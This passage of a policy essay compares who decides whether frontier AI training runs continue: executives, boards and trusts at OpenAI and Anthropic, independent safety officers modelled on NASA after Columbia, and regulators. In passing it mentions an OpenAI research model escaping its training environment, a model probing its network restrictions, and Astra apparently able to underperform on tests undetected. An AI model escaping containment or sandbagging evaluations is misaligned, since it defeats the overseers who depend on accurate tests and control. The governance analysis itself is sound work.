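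Leadership can also influence the evidence before SAG sees it, because leadership controls the resources for testing. Constantin describes a dispute over whether OpenAI kept its Preparedness team. Even if OpenAI is right that it did, Appendix B does not require leadership to get SAG's consent before reorganising the people who produce SAG's evidence.

The vague standard for safeguards makes all of this harder to detect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk because the same phrase could apply to any level of danger. If advisers can almost always argue that safeguards meet the standard, the chief executive will rarely have to overrule them. The company's records may then show no use of the power to accept residual risk, even when the company is taking a large risk.

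The remaining defence of OpenAI's arrangement is that the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. The 2023 commentary accepts that the board can do this in theory, but questions whether it would be fully informed and feel able to use its power. At that time, SAG was supposed to send its reports to the board and leadership simultaneously. Under Appendix B, SAG now sends its recommendations to leadership, while the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for more.

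## The view that a board or trust should have the last word

Supporters of this view want a company's directors, or trustees who choose the directors, to decide whether work on a critical-risk model continues. A board can usually dismiss its chief executive, which already gives it the last word on everything the company does in a loose sense, but supporters want it or the trustees to make this decision directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have each built part of such an arrangement, although executives at both companies still make the ordinary decision to continue.

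### Powers over a run that has already started

If management needs the board's prior approval, work is delayed while the directors deliberate. The rule needs a trigger that everyone can recognise in advance, such as the start of a large training run or a restart after a pause. It is harder to apply when a model crosses a capability threshold partway through a run, because nobody planned when that would happen. The rule then has to specify whether the run stops until the board has met.

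If a board has the right to reverse decisions, training continues until the board acts. By then the company has more capable weights that someone could steal, and the model has had more time to misbehave. When an OpenAI research model escaped its training environment on 20 September 2026, a board that met the next morning could have stopped further training but could not have undone the escape.

A right to information does not by itself let directors stop anything, but it does determine how early they can use their other powers. For example, a committee that first hears of a restart at its next quarterly meeting has had no real say in the decision.

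Directors who can only dismiss the chief executive are in the worst position. While the training run continues, they must find a successor who will order it stopped, and they must persuade the staff to accept the change. They may also value the chief executive's other work, so they will probably use this power only in extreme cases.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, among its members. Altman left it that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of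 Sony. Company leaders were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it could, with the full board, delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request such delays, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company because only the Foundation can appoint its directors. The Safety and Security Committee stayed with the Foundation. At the time, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation's board would mostly be overseeing its own members.

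The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have challenged the change. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published her terms for not objecting on 28 October 2025, and California's, Rob Bonta, secured similar ones in a memorandum of understanding. Under the terms, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. The SSC's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The Foundation also had a year to ensure that at least one other of its directors was not on the company's board.

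Under Delaware's terms, the SSC oversees safety practices in both the development and the deployment of models. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. The terms don't explicitly let it halt development. The committee could argue that a pause in training is a safeguard it may require, but management could answer that "up to and including" marks the limit of the power and that stopping a training run exceeds it. On management's reading, the SSC could have blocked Astra's public launch in September 2026 but not the restart of the large training run a few days earlier.

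On paper, the full board has a wider power, because Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework lets it reverse the chief executive's decisions, including those about training. But OpenAI wrote Appendix B in April 2025, before it had two boards, and the text does not make clear which board now has this power.

### Who decides under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has changed its decision rules several times. Its 2023 policy required quarterly reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and required the board to approve the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. Anthropic dropped the advance approval in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

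By version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the decision clearly belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff compiled a report on the safeguards, and the two executives made the "ultimate determination" on whether the safeguards met the required standard. If they decided to proceed with deployment and training, they had to share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) "before moving forward". The directors and trustees therefore had a chance to object, but no vote. The policy also required training to pause if a model became as capable as one that needed stronger security than the company had.

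Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, removed the commitment to pause and based the decision on the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide, and their decision now explicitly covers "any downstream deployment or development plans". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) learn of the decision "promptly" after the executives approve the report, which is later than under version 2.2.

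In return, the board and the LTBT each gained a veto over the Risk Report, but only when an argument about marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward. Requiring outside consent makes sense here because a company that wants to continue will find it convenient to argue that its models add little risk.

| RSP versions | Who decides | Role of the board and the LTBT |
|---|---|---|
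| 1.0 (September 2023) | Not stated for the ordinary case | Receive quarterly reports; the board approves tests in advance |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receive the decision before the company proceeds |
| 3.0 and 3.1 (from February 2026) | The same two executives | Receive the decision after approval; both must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
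| 3.2 to 3.4 (from April 2026) | The same two executives | As in 3.0, and the LTBT can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |

### Gaps in the approval rule

The veto applies only if marginal risk plays a major role in the company's decision, in which case the board and the LTBT must approve it. If the company relies partly on marginal risk, the policy requires it to publish extra analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, describes the veto more broadly, as applying when a decision is "partly based" on marginal risk.

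Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the role was major. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so one of the two executives seeking approval for their decision may also determine whether they need it. The board could insist on a vote, but it would first have to notice that the executives might be avoiding one.

The reporting schedule is also poorly suited to decisions about training. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. The report must cover all publicly released models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier reports described. A model still in training that nobody yet uses for other work can fall outside this requirement. If Anthropic starts using a dangerous model internally between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of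 recognising the danger, and the next Risk Report must discuss whether the decision still looks reasonable. The directors and trustees might therefore not review a decision until weeks or months after the company acted on it.

Since a Risk Report can include development plans, a cautious chief executive could put a large training run to the board before it starts. The policy allows this but requires it only if the marginal-risk rule applies.

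### What version 3.2 added

In April 2026 the LTBT gained more independent access to evidence. Anthropic announced that version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Previously, the company only had to consult the trust when choosing them. Version 3.2 also formally required regular briefings for the trust on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analysis, so the trustees should hear about development between reports.

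The reviewers may still finish too late to inform the board and the LTBT. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to those two bodies, and asks for comments within 30 days. It hopes the reviews will be complete before the two bodies consider the report, and may later require this. Until it does, trustees who must approve a report could wait for the reviews, because the policy sets no deadline for the trustees' vote.

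Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, left these powers unchanged. It did allow a Risk Report to describe the company's models and activities as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted time to make the reports thorough, but a training run can change a model considerably in a month.

The board also decides on changes to the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. This is an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement, in which the chief executive decides on changes to the rules that bind the chief executive. However, because the board only has to consult the LTBT, it could remove the trust's veto over Risk Reports without the trust's consent.

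### How much of the board the trust controls

If the directors removed the veto, the trust's remedy would be to replace them. The trust holds Class T stock, which carries votes for directors but no financial value. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that the stock let the trust elect one of five directors when Anthropic created it, and that this number was to rise to two and then three, a majority.

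On 26 October 2026, Anthropic restated the arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, an application to sell shares to the public. Under the arrangement, the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders receive a share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

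*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes an important limit that the word "generally" obscures. The trust elects three of the seven directors directly. Other stockholders elect another three, and the founders hold most of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but the appointment needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The trust also needs that consent to remove the seventh director.

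Suppose the trust's three directors want to stop a training run and three others want it to continue. The seventh director then decides. The trust cannot replace that director on its own, and the founders cannot install their own candidate on their own, so the seat is a compromise between them. But the trust does not have the last word in a dispute with the founders, because it can be sure of only three of the seven votes.

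The trust was weaker shortly before the filing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that four of the board's seven seats were trust seats, one of them vacant, and that the chief executive could break a tie. If the trust's three remaining directors had voted to stop a run and the other three had voted to continue, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided.

The trust's authority over particular models is also narrow. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Their veto over some Risk Reports comes from the company's voluntary safety policy, not from their stock.

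Others may be able to override the trust. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check exactly how. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is better protected from outside investors than from the people whose decisions it is supposed to check. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

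### Why directors might judge better than executives

Outside directors usually have less at stake in a training run than the chief executive, because they have not promised the model to investors or led the work on it. Trustees can have even less at stake. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep trustees from having any financial interest in the company, so they should gain nothing when a new model raises the company's value.

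The law also gives directors some room to put safety first. In an ordinary company, directors who turn down a large profit may have to justify themselves to stockholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests. Anthropic is one, and its directors must balance stockholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and its public purpose.

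The attorneys general's terms for OpenAI go further. On safety questions, they require directors to consider only the mission, so directors could not continue a risky run because the returns are large, as a duty to balance interests would allow. Directors would have to argue that the run serves the mission, which is a demanding test if they apply it honestly. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that powerful AI benefits all of humanity, and a confident board could decide that staying ahead of less careful rivals serves that purpose.

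Enforcement is weak at both companies. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for failing to balance the interests, so people harmed by an accident cannot bring that claim. The attorneys general can enforce their terms against OpenAI, but they have no comparable agreement with Anthropic.

The chief executive can overrule or disband a committee of staff, but must obey a lawful order from the board. A company that wants a binding check on its chief executive therefore has to involve the board, even if the board's only role is to protect the people who hold the veto.

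### Dependence on management and lack of time

Directors work part-time and get most of their information from management. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and two executives approve it before the board and the trust receive it. A report can mislead without containing a false statement if staff ran the wrong tests or made a weakness sound routine.

Both companies have tried to reduce this dependence. The SSC's chair can attend meetings of the OpenAI company board, and the guidelines of September 2026 give the committee access to the safety documents for training runs. Anthropic's board and trust receive each Risk Report and the internal feedback on it. External review is probably the best measure, because the trust can request it without management's agreement. Reviewers still work mainly from the company's report, so they can spot a bad argument more easily than they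 can notice that a test was never run.

Boards are also slow, but this matters less if staff and automatic systems can stop the work and the board only decides whether to resume it. The August 2026 pause in OpenAI's largest run was long enough for four committee members to read a report, question its author and vote.

Frequent pauses would make this harder, because a committee that had to approve every restart would either delay harmless work or start approving requests without reading them. The company could reserve the board's vote for restarts after a serious incident or for runs above a certain size, and leave the rest to staff.

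### Little technical expertise, especially at Anthropic

A board that gets all the evidence in time may still fail to understand it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October 2026 that the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A pharmaceutical executive knows a good deal about judging whether evidence of safety is sufficient, but neither member is an AI specialist.

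The same is true of at least some trustees. Anthropic says the trust's expertise includes AI safety, but its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. When the trust added a member in January 2026, Anthropic emphasised the new trustee's background in law, governance and international affairs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

OpenAI's committee is better equipped, especially for Astra. Kolter researches the security of AI models, and Nakasone spent years on offensive and defensive cyber operations. But their expertise helps with the development decision only if OpenAI asks them about training as well as release.

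A board or trust needs technical expertise to judge some questions, such as whether a monitoring system would catch a deceptive model. Others, such as how much risk the public should bear, are matters of values, which a former diplomat may judge as well as an engineer. Most decisions to continue development involve both kinds of question, so a generalist board would need specialists who report to it rather than to the chief executive.

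### Pressure from investors

Independent directors cannot ignore the company's finances. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told *Time* magazine in 2024 that directors chosen by the trust owe duties to stockholders too. If they have the same legal duties as other directors, having the trust choose them may change their decisions less than the company's supporters hope.

Selling shares to the public could increase the pressure on Anthropic, although The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that the company was expected to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience as it burned billions of dollars. Ordinary investors will have little voting power. The trust and the founders can together elect the whole board, and KSL reported that this insulates the company from investors who want faster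 returns.

Directors face financial pressure as well as pressure from votes. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company that has promised to spend so much needs rapidly growing revenue, so its directors may be reluctant to pause development for long even if no investor can remove them. The founders' majority doesn't relieve this pressure, because the founders run the business that has to pay.

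Public investors might also make a board's decisions easier to check. Gadinis expects a listed company to disclose more, partly because the law requires it and partly because investors will keep asking questions. But investors will ask most about what affects the share price, which may not include the safeguards on a model still in training.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board (D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist) used the board's power to dismiss the chief executive, Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave staff no detailed explanation, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision only moments before the public did. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees,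 including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Many people concluded that a board's formal authority means little at an AI company. OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to act and no financial stake, as supporters of independent boards recommend. But the company's value depended on employees who could quit together and on an investor that could hire them all. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On this reading, a board that stopped a valuable training run would face the same revolt and lose again.

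Others blame the way the directors used their power. The directors surprised everyone, did not explain their decision and had no successor whom the staff would accept. They had not announced a safety finding that employees could examine. WilmerHale, the law firm that later investigated for OpenAI, concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. A board with a narrower power, an agreed procedure and published reasons might have done better.

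The second reading fits the development decision better. If a board blocks one training run, the chief executive, the jobs and the existing products remain, so employees have much less reason to leave. Some might support the board if they had seen the evidence. The first reading still applies to a long halt that threatens the value of everyone's shares. No AI company's board is publicly known to have tried such a halt against its chief executive's wishes.

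The crisis also shows how a board's dependence on management can turn an ordinary disagreement into an emergency. Toner later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter and Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If her account is right, the directors used their most drastic power, dismissing Altman, partly because they lacked the reliable information they needed to use milder ones. OpenAI's leadership disputed that safety was behind the dismissal and pointed to WilmerHale's findings. Two years after the crisis, the attorneys general secured the SSC chair's right to attend meetings and receive the information given to directors, which directly addresses the board's dependence on management.

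### Board approval above a capability level

Williams and Freund suggest that the company could require board approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability level, which is a simpler rule than Anthropic's test for marginal risk. They expect this to add relatively little burden while meaningfully increasing accountability. The model's capabilities would determine whether a vote is required, so executives could not avoid one by changing how they justify their decision.

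The proposal covers deployment, but a company could extend it to development by requiring the same approval before a large training run starts or resumes after a safety pause. This would cost more, because expensive computers might sit idle while the directors deliberate. Management could reduce the idle time by sending the board its evidence while the engineers are still preparing the safeguards.

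Much would depend on how the trigger was worded. If OpenAI had needed the board's approval only after formally classifying Astra as Critical, it could have restarted its largest run in August 2026 without a vote. A rule that applied as soon as the company could not rule out a Critical capability would have taken effect three weeks before the restart. Anthropic's 2025 policy used this kind of trigger, requiring the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

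## The view that an independent safety function should be able to stop work

Supporters of a third arrangement would give the power to stop work to a risk officer or safety team inside the company but outside the chain of managers who build and sell its models. The officer or team could follow training runs from day to day, which a part-time board can't do. If they refused to let a run start or resume, the run could not go ahead unless a higher body, preferably the board, overruled the refusal in writing. The board would then have to study only the disputed runs.

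The chief executive would keep control of strategy, staff and money, and could still cancel a run that the officer had approved. The work could continue only if both agreed.

### Three lines of defence in one training run

The proposal builds on the three lines of defense, a way of dividing up risk management that many industries regard as best practice. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, suggested how AI companies could adopt it, because it is not always clear who in them is responsible for managing risk. The first line is the people whose work creates the risk, and who manage it day to day. The second is specialists who set standards and challenge the first line's judgement. The third is internal audit, employees who check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs and report to the board. Schuett expected this structure to expose gaps in a company's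 risk coverage and to help the board oversee management.

Suppose OpenAI had applied the model to the large reinforcement learning run it restarted in August 2026. The work might have divided like this:

| | Before the restart | During the run | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line: the training team and its leader | Build the isolated environments and write the safety case | Respond to alerts and pause suspicious jobs | Report incidents and fix their causes |
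| Second line: the safety officer and staff | Set the containment standard, attack the environments, and approve or refuse the restart | Test saved versions of the model and order a stop if necessary | Decide whether an incident calls for a stricter standard |
| Third line: internal auditors | Check that the approval process works, without approving the run | Sample alerts to see how staff handled them | Tell the board whether the others followed the rules |

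The auditors don't approve the run, because they would later have to audit their own decision. They could compare the list of jobs that used tools with the list of jobs the monitors covered, or check whether staff had paused each job with an unresolved alert within 30 minutes. These checks would probably be too slow to prevent a bad restart, but they could reveal that staff weren't following a rule in practice.

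Dividing the work this way does not determine who wins a disagreement. In many companies the second line can only advise, so giving it a veto would be an addition to the model.

American policy moved towards the three lines in 2026, but without the veto. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to have internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later promised to form the internal team by 31 December. The team is supposed to check that staff fix any problems, but the reported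 terms don't let it stop a run while they do.

### How a veto differs from advice

If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had advised against the August restart, the chief executive could have gone ahead anyway. If SAG had held a veto, its objection would have kept the run on hold while the two sides argued. The delay would have given the people who wanted to continue a reason to produce better evidence quickly.

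The strength of a safety officer's veto depends on who can override it and how. If the chief executive can do so with a signed note, the officer is still an adviser, though one whose objections are recorded. If only the board can override the veto, the chief executive must persuade people outside management.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines come fairly close to this view by giving the head of safety a veto. The veto's value depends on how freely the head of safety can use it and whether the chief executive can overrule it.

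### NASA before and after the Columbia accident

NASA has tried for decades to make its safety staff independent. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Managers declined to get pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and the programme's safety staff did not speak up.

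The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced NASA's failure to make its safety organisation independent back to the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The commission that investigated the accident had recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA, independent of its other programmes. NASA created an office within months but did not give its head direct authority, and the programmes continued to fund the safety staff who checked them. Government auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, and another review found in 1999 that the safety organisation was still not independent enough. In 2002, less than a year before Columbia was lost, a task force proposed that an independent safety body hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a shuttle for flight.

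NASA told the investigators of the Columbia shuttle accident that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. The investigators concluded that this was not true in practice. An AI company could likewise give its safety staff a right to stop work that they can't use in practice if they depend on the people who want to continue.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority for the shuttle. The authority would write the technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," one of the investigators, Stephen Turcotte, said in a report by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

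The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies. Over 22 years, shuttle managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem, so the strike on Columbia did not alarm them. An AI company faces the same temptation if its training team decides whether a model's probing of its network restrictions is an incident or just a bug.

The investigators' models for NASA were organisations that already separated safety decisions from schedules and budgets. The US Navy's reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, and the launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. These figures are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of independence, because the rockets and budgets may have differed too. Naval reactors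 also change much more slowly than AI models.

NASA needed only a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttle could fly again. By 2004, it had set up an Engineering and Safety Center for independent tests and reviews, a narrower job than ruling on every exception to the standards. A panel that reviewed the return to flight in 2005 gave NASA mostly high marks, but some panel members wrote in an appendix that NASA still suffered from "smugness substituting for knowledge" (Kestenbaum, 2005, *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*).

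The shuttle flew 22 more missions without another loss before it retired in 2011, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of flying another 22 safely.

More than twenty years after the accident, NASA's safety advisers still worry about technical authority. According to NASA, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the fatal Apollo 1 fire of 1967, included it among the agency's biggest challenges in its 2025 report. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* says the panel wanted technical authority to have assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, enough resources, and steady support from leaders. The panel doubted that NASA could maintain effective oversight while losing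 staff. Understaffing can leave an authority unable to use its formal powers. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported that budget cuts would shrink the agency's workforce to its smallest since 1960.

### What independence requires

NASA's experience suggests some conditions for a veto that an AI company's safety officer could really use:

- The board, rather than the chief executive, appoints the officer for a long fixed term and is the only body that can dismiss them. The director of the Navy's reactor programme serves at least eight years, compared with one year for members of SAG.
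- The board sets the officer's pay, which doesn't depend on launches or revenue. This is hard to arrange at companies that pay senior staff largely in shares.
- The safety function has its own budget for people and computing power. If the research division can ration the computers used for testing, it can limit what the officer finds out.
- The officer's reports go to the board and the chief executive at the same time, without passing through the managers whose work they criticise.
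- The officer can stop jobs directly, and nobody can restart them without the officer's approval or a written override.

The last condition is partly an engineering problem. If engineers can restart a run with their usual passwords, the officer's refusal works only if they cooperate. A central stopping system like OpenAI's Control Room could enforce a veto if the officer had the authority to use it and the training team could not reverse the order.

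OpenAI, by contrast, put its safety teams under a research leader in July 2026, for the second time in less than two years. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice-president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving. If the safety teams still reported to Glaese in September, the head of safety could veto a training run but worked for an executive who was also responsible for research.

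Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal authority than SAG, because the officer decides together with the chief executive. If both must agree, the officer effectively has a veto. But in October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer, so the post was within the research chain of command. Anthropic still scored highest for describing such a role in the 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues.

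### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

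The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Nobody disputes that OpenAI gave responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff within existing teams, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts disagree about whether specialists who report to the same boss still count as a Preparedness team. What they are called matters less than whether someone examines all their evidence together.

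A model's hacking ability affects whether a test environment can contain it, even when biologists are running the test. If only the cybersecurity specialists knew that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected, their colleagues might take a low biology score at face value. Each specialist might also accept a residual risk that seemed tolerable on its own, without anyone assessing the combined risk.

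The space shuttle Columbia was lost because foam from one part of the shuttle damaged another. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed a lack of integrated management across the programme among the causes of the accident. It recommended a combined analysis of hazards and a reorganised office to oversee how the parts fitted together.

OpenAI's arrangement may still work. A biologist who sits with other biologists will probably hear about a new danger sooner than a central team would. Jain can compare the results, and so can SAG, whose members come from different parts of the company. But Jain also has teams to run, and SAG relies on reports that other people prepare. OpenAI could assign a few people to see all the raw results and write one assessment of each major run. The safety officer would need an assessment like this to use a veto well, since a refusal based on evidence from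 one subject could miss the main risk.

### Safety staff may be too far from the work

Separating safety staff from a project can leave them without the knowledge or contacts to influence it. The engineers who assessed the damage to the space shuttle Columbia had the right expertise and a good leader, but their instructions were vague and they had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The investigators considered this the most compelling reason communication was so poor. A safety officer who first learns of a training run from a finished report could have the same problem.

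The best argument for OpenAI's July reorganisation is that safety researchers who work within the research division can hear about plans early and suggest changes while they are still easy to make. But safety researchers can work alongside the training team without reporting to its managers. The Aerospace Corporation's staff follow a launch from the design stage until after the flight, and the Navy's reactor programme regularly moves headquarters staff into the field. An AI company could embed safety engineers in each large training project while the safety officer decides their pay and promotion.

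In the Navy's reactor programme, the technical authority is itself responsible for safety and decides on exceptions to the requirements, instead of a separate office adding safety at the end. Under a similar arrangement, an AI safety officer would write the rules for containing models and grant any exceptions, as well as reviewing the training team's plans.

### A veto could stop too much work

Supporters of executive authority worry that a safety officer would block work too often. NASA's history provides little support for this fear, because its safety staff mostly failed to object when they should have. But those staff had little authority, and an officer with a secure job and a strong veto might behave differently.

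The officer could let some work continue within limits instead of stopping all of it. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the US Navy started a safety programme that let a vessel operate only within limits on its depth and manoeuvres until inspectors had independently recertified it. An AI safety officer could likewise allow small runs without tools while holding back the largest run. The company could also require the officer to specify what evidence would persuade them to lift a refusal, and let the chief executive take the case to the board after a few days.

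A veto can also lead a training team to take fewer precautions because it expects the safety officer to catch mistakes, while the officer may assume the team has done its own checks. The Columbia investigators warned that extra layers of protection make an organisation more complex and are not always the best choice.

### Independent staff can still be captured

Safety staff can come to share the interests of the people they oversee without anyone breaking a rule. At NASA, safety careers lost prestige, and the shuttle programme came to decide for itself how much oversight it needed. At an AI company, the safety officer may own shares, believe in the mission and have close friends on the training team. The pressure is lower if the board appoints the officer and the safety function has separate funding, but the officer would still need courage to delay a training run that the company's plans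 depended on.

Internal auditors could look for signs of capture, for example by checking whether the officer approved runs that failed the company's own tests. Most of the companies in the 2025 assessment had not committed to using auditors this way. The auditors would also be employees and share some of the officer's loyalties.

Auditors could judge the officer's independence more easily from the changes the officer demanded before each approval, and whether the training team made them, than from the number of refusals. An officer who never refuses a run may lack independence, or may be so effective that the training team fixes problems before asking for approval.

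## The view that governments or outside reviewers should decide

An accident with a critical-risk model could hurt people who never worked for the company, invested in it or agreed to the risk. Even a very independent safety officer still works for that company. Supporters of outside authority conclude that no company should have the final say over how much danger it may impose on everyone else. They can believe this without thinking executives are dishonest, just as most countries limit how much waste a factory may put in a river even if its owner is scrupulous.

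*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) applied this argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had just called for slower AI development. Karpf pointed out that even if Amodei's concern was genuine, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei also thinks self-regulation is not enough, but his main reason is that one careless company can endanger the public even if all the others behave well. That argument would hold even if internal checks worked perfectly at every company that adopted them.

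### Four kinds of outside power

People who call for government oversight may want any of four powers:

- With a licence, the company may not start or continue the work until an authority approves. If the authority does nothing, the work waits.
- With a power to prohibit, the company may continue until the authority orders it to stop. If the authority does nothing, the work goes on.
- With compulsory testing, the company must give outsiders access to the model and its safeguards, but a bad result does not by itself stop anything.
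- With advice, the company can ignore what it hears.

OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August 2026. If it had needed a licence, the run would have stayed on hold until OpenAI convinced officials that its new training environments were secure. If officials had instead had the power to prohibit the run, they would have had to learn of the restart and make a case against it while training continued. If testing had been compulsory, outside experts could have tested the environments by attacking them, and OpenAI would then have decided what to do about the results.

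### The European rule on proceeding with development

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies must assess and reduce the risks, and must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model. A voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. The text of its chapter on the most advanced models, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out the following process:

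1. The company writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk and its reasons for them.
2. During development it runs quick tests, which can be automated, at points it has chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training. The results may prompt a deeper assessment.
3. In a full assessment, the company identifies and analyses the risks and determines whether they are acceptable.
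4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

Under Commitment 4 of the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the company then uses its finding to decide whether to proceed with developing the model, putting it on the market and using it. The Code is therefore clearer than OpenAI's framework in requiring someone to decide whether development continues. But the company sets the criteria, makes the finding and takes the decision. It must describe "whether and, if so, by what process" governments and other outsiders influence the decision, so it could apparently comply by writing that they have no influence.

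The Code is also stricter about release than about training. A company must complete a full assessment at least before it puts a model on the market. A model in training needs only the quick tests, unless their results or certain other events require more.

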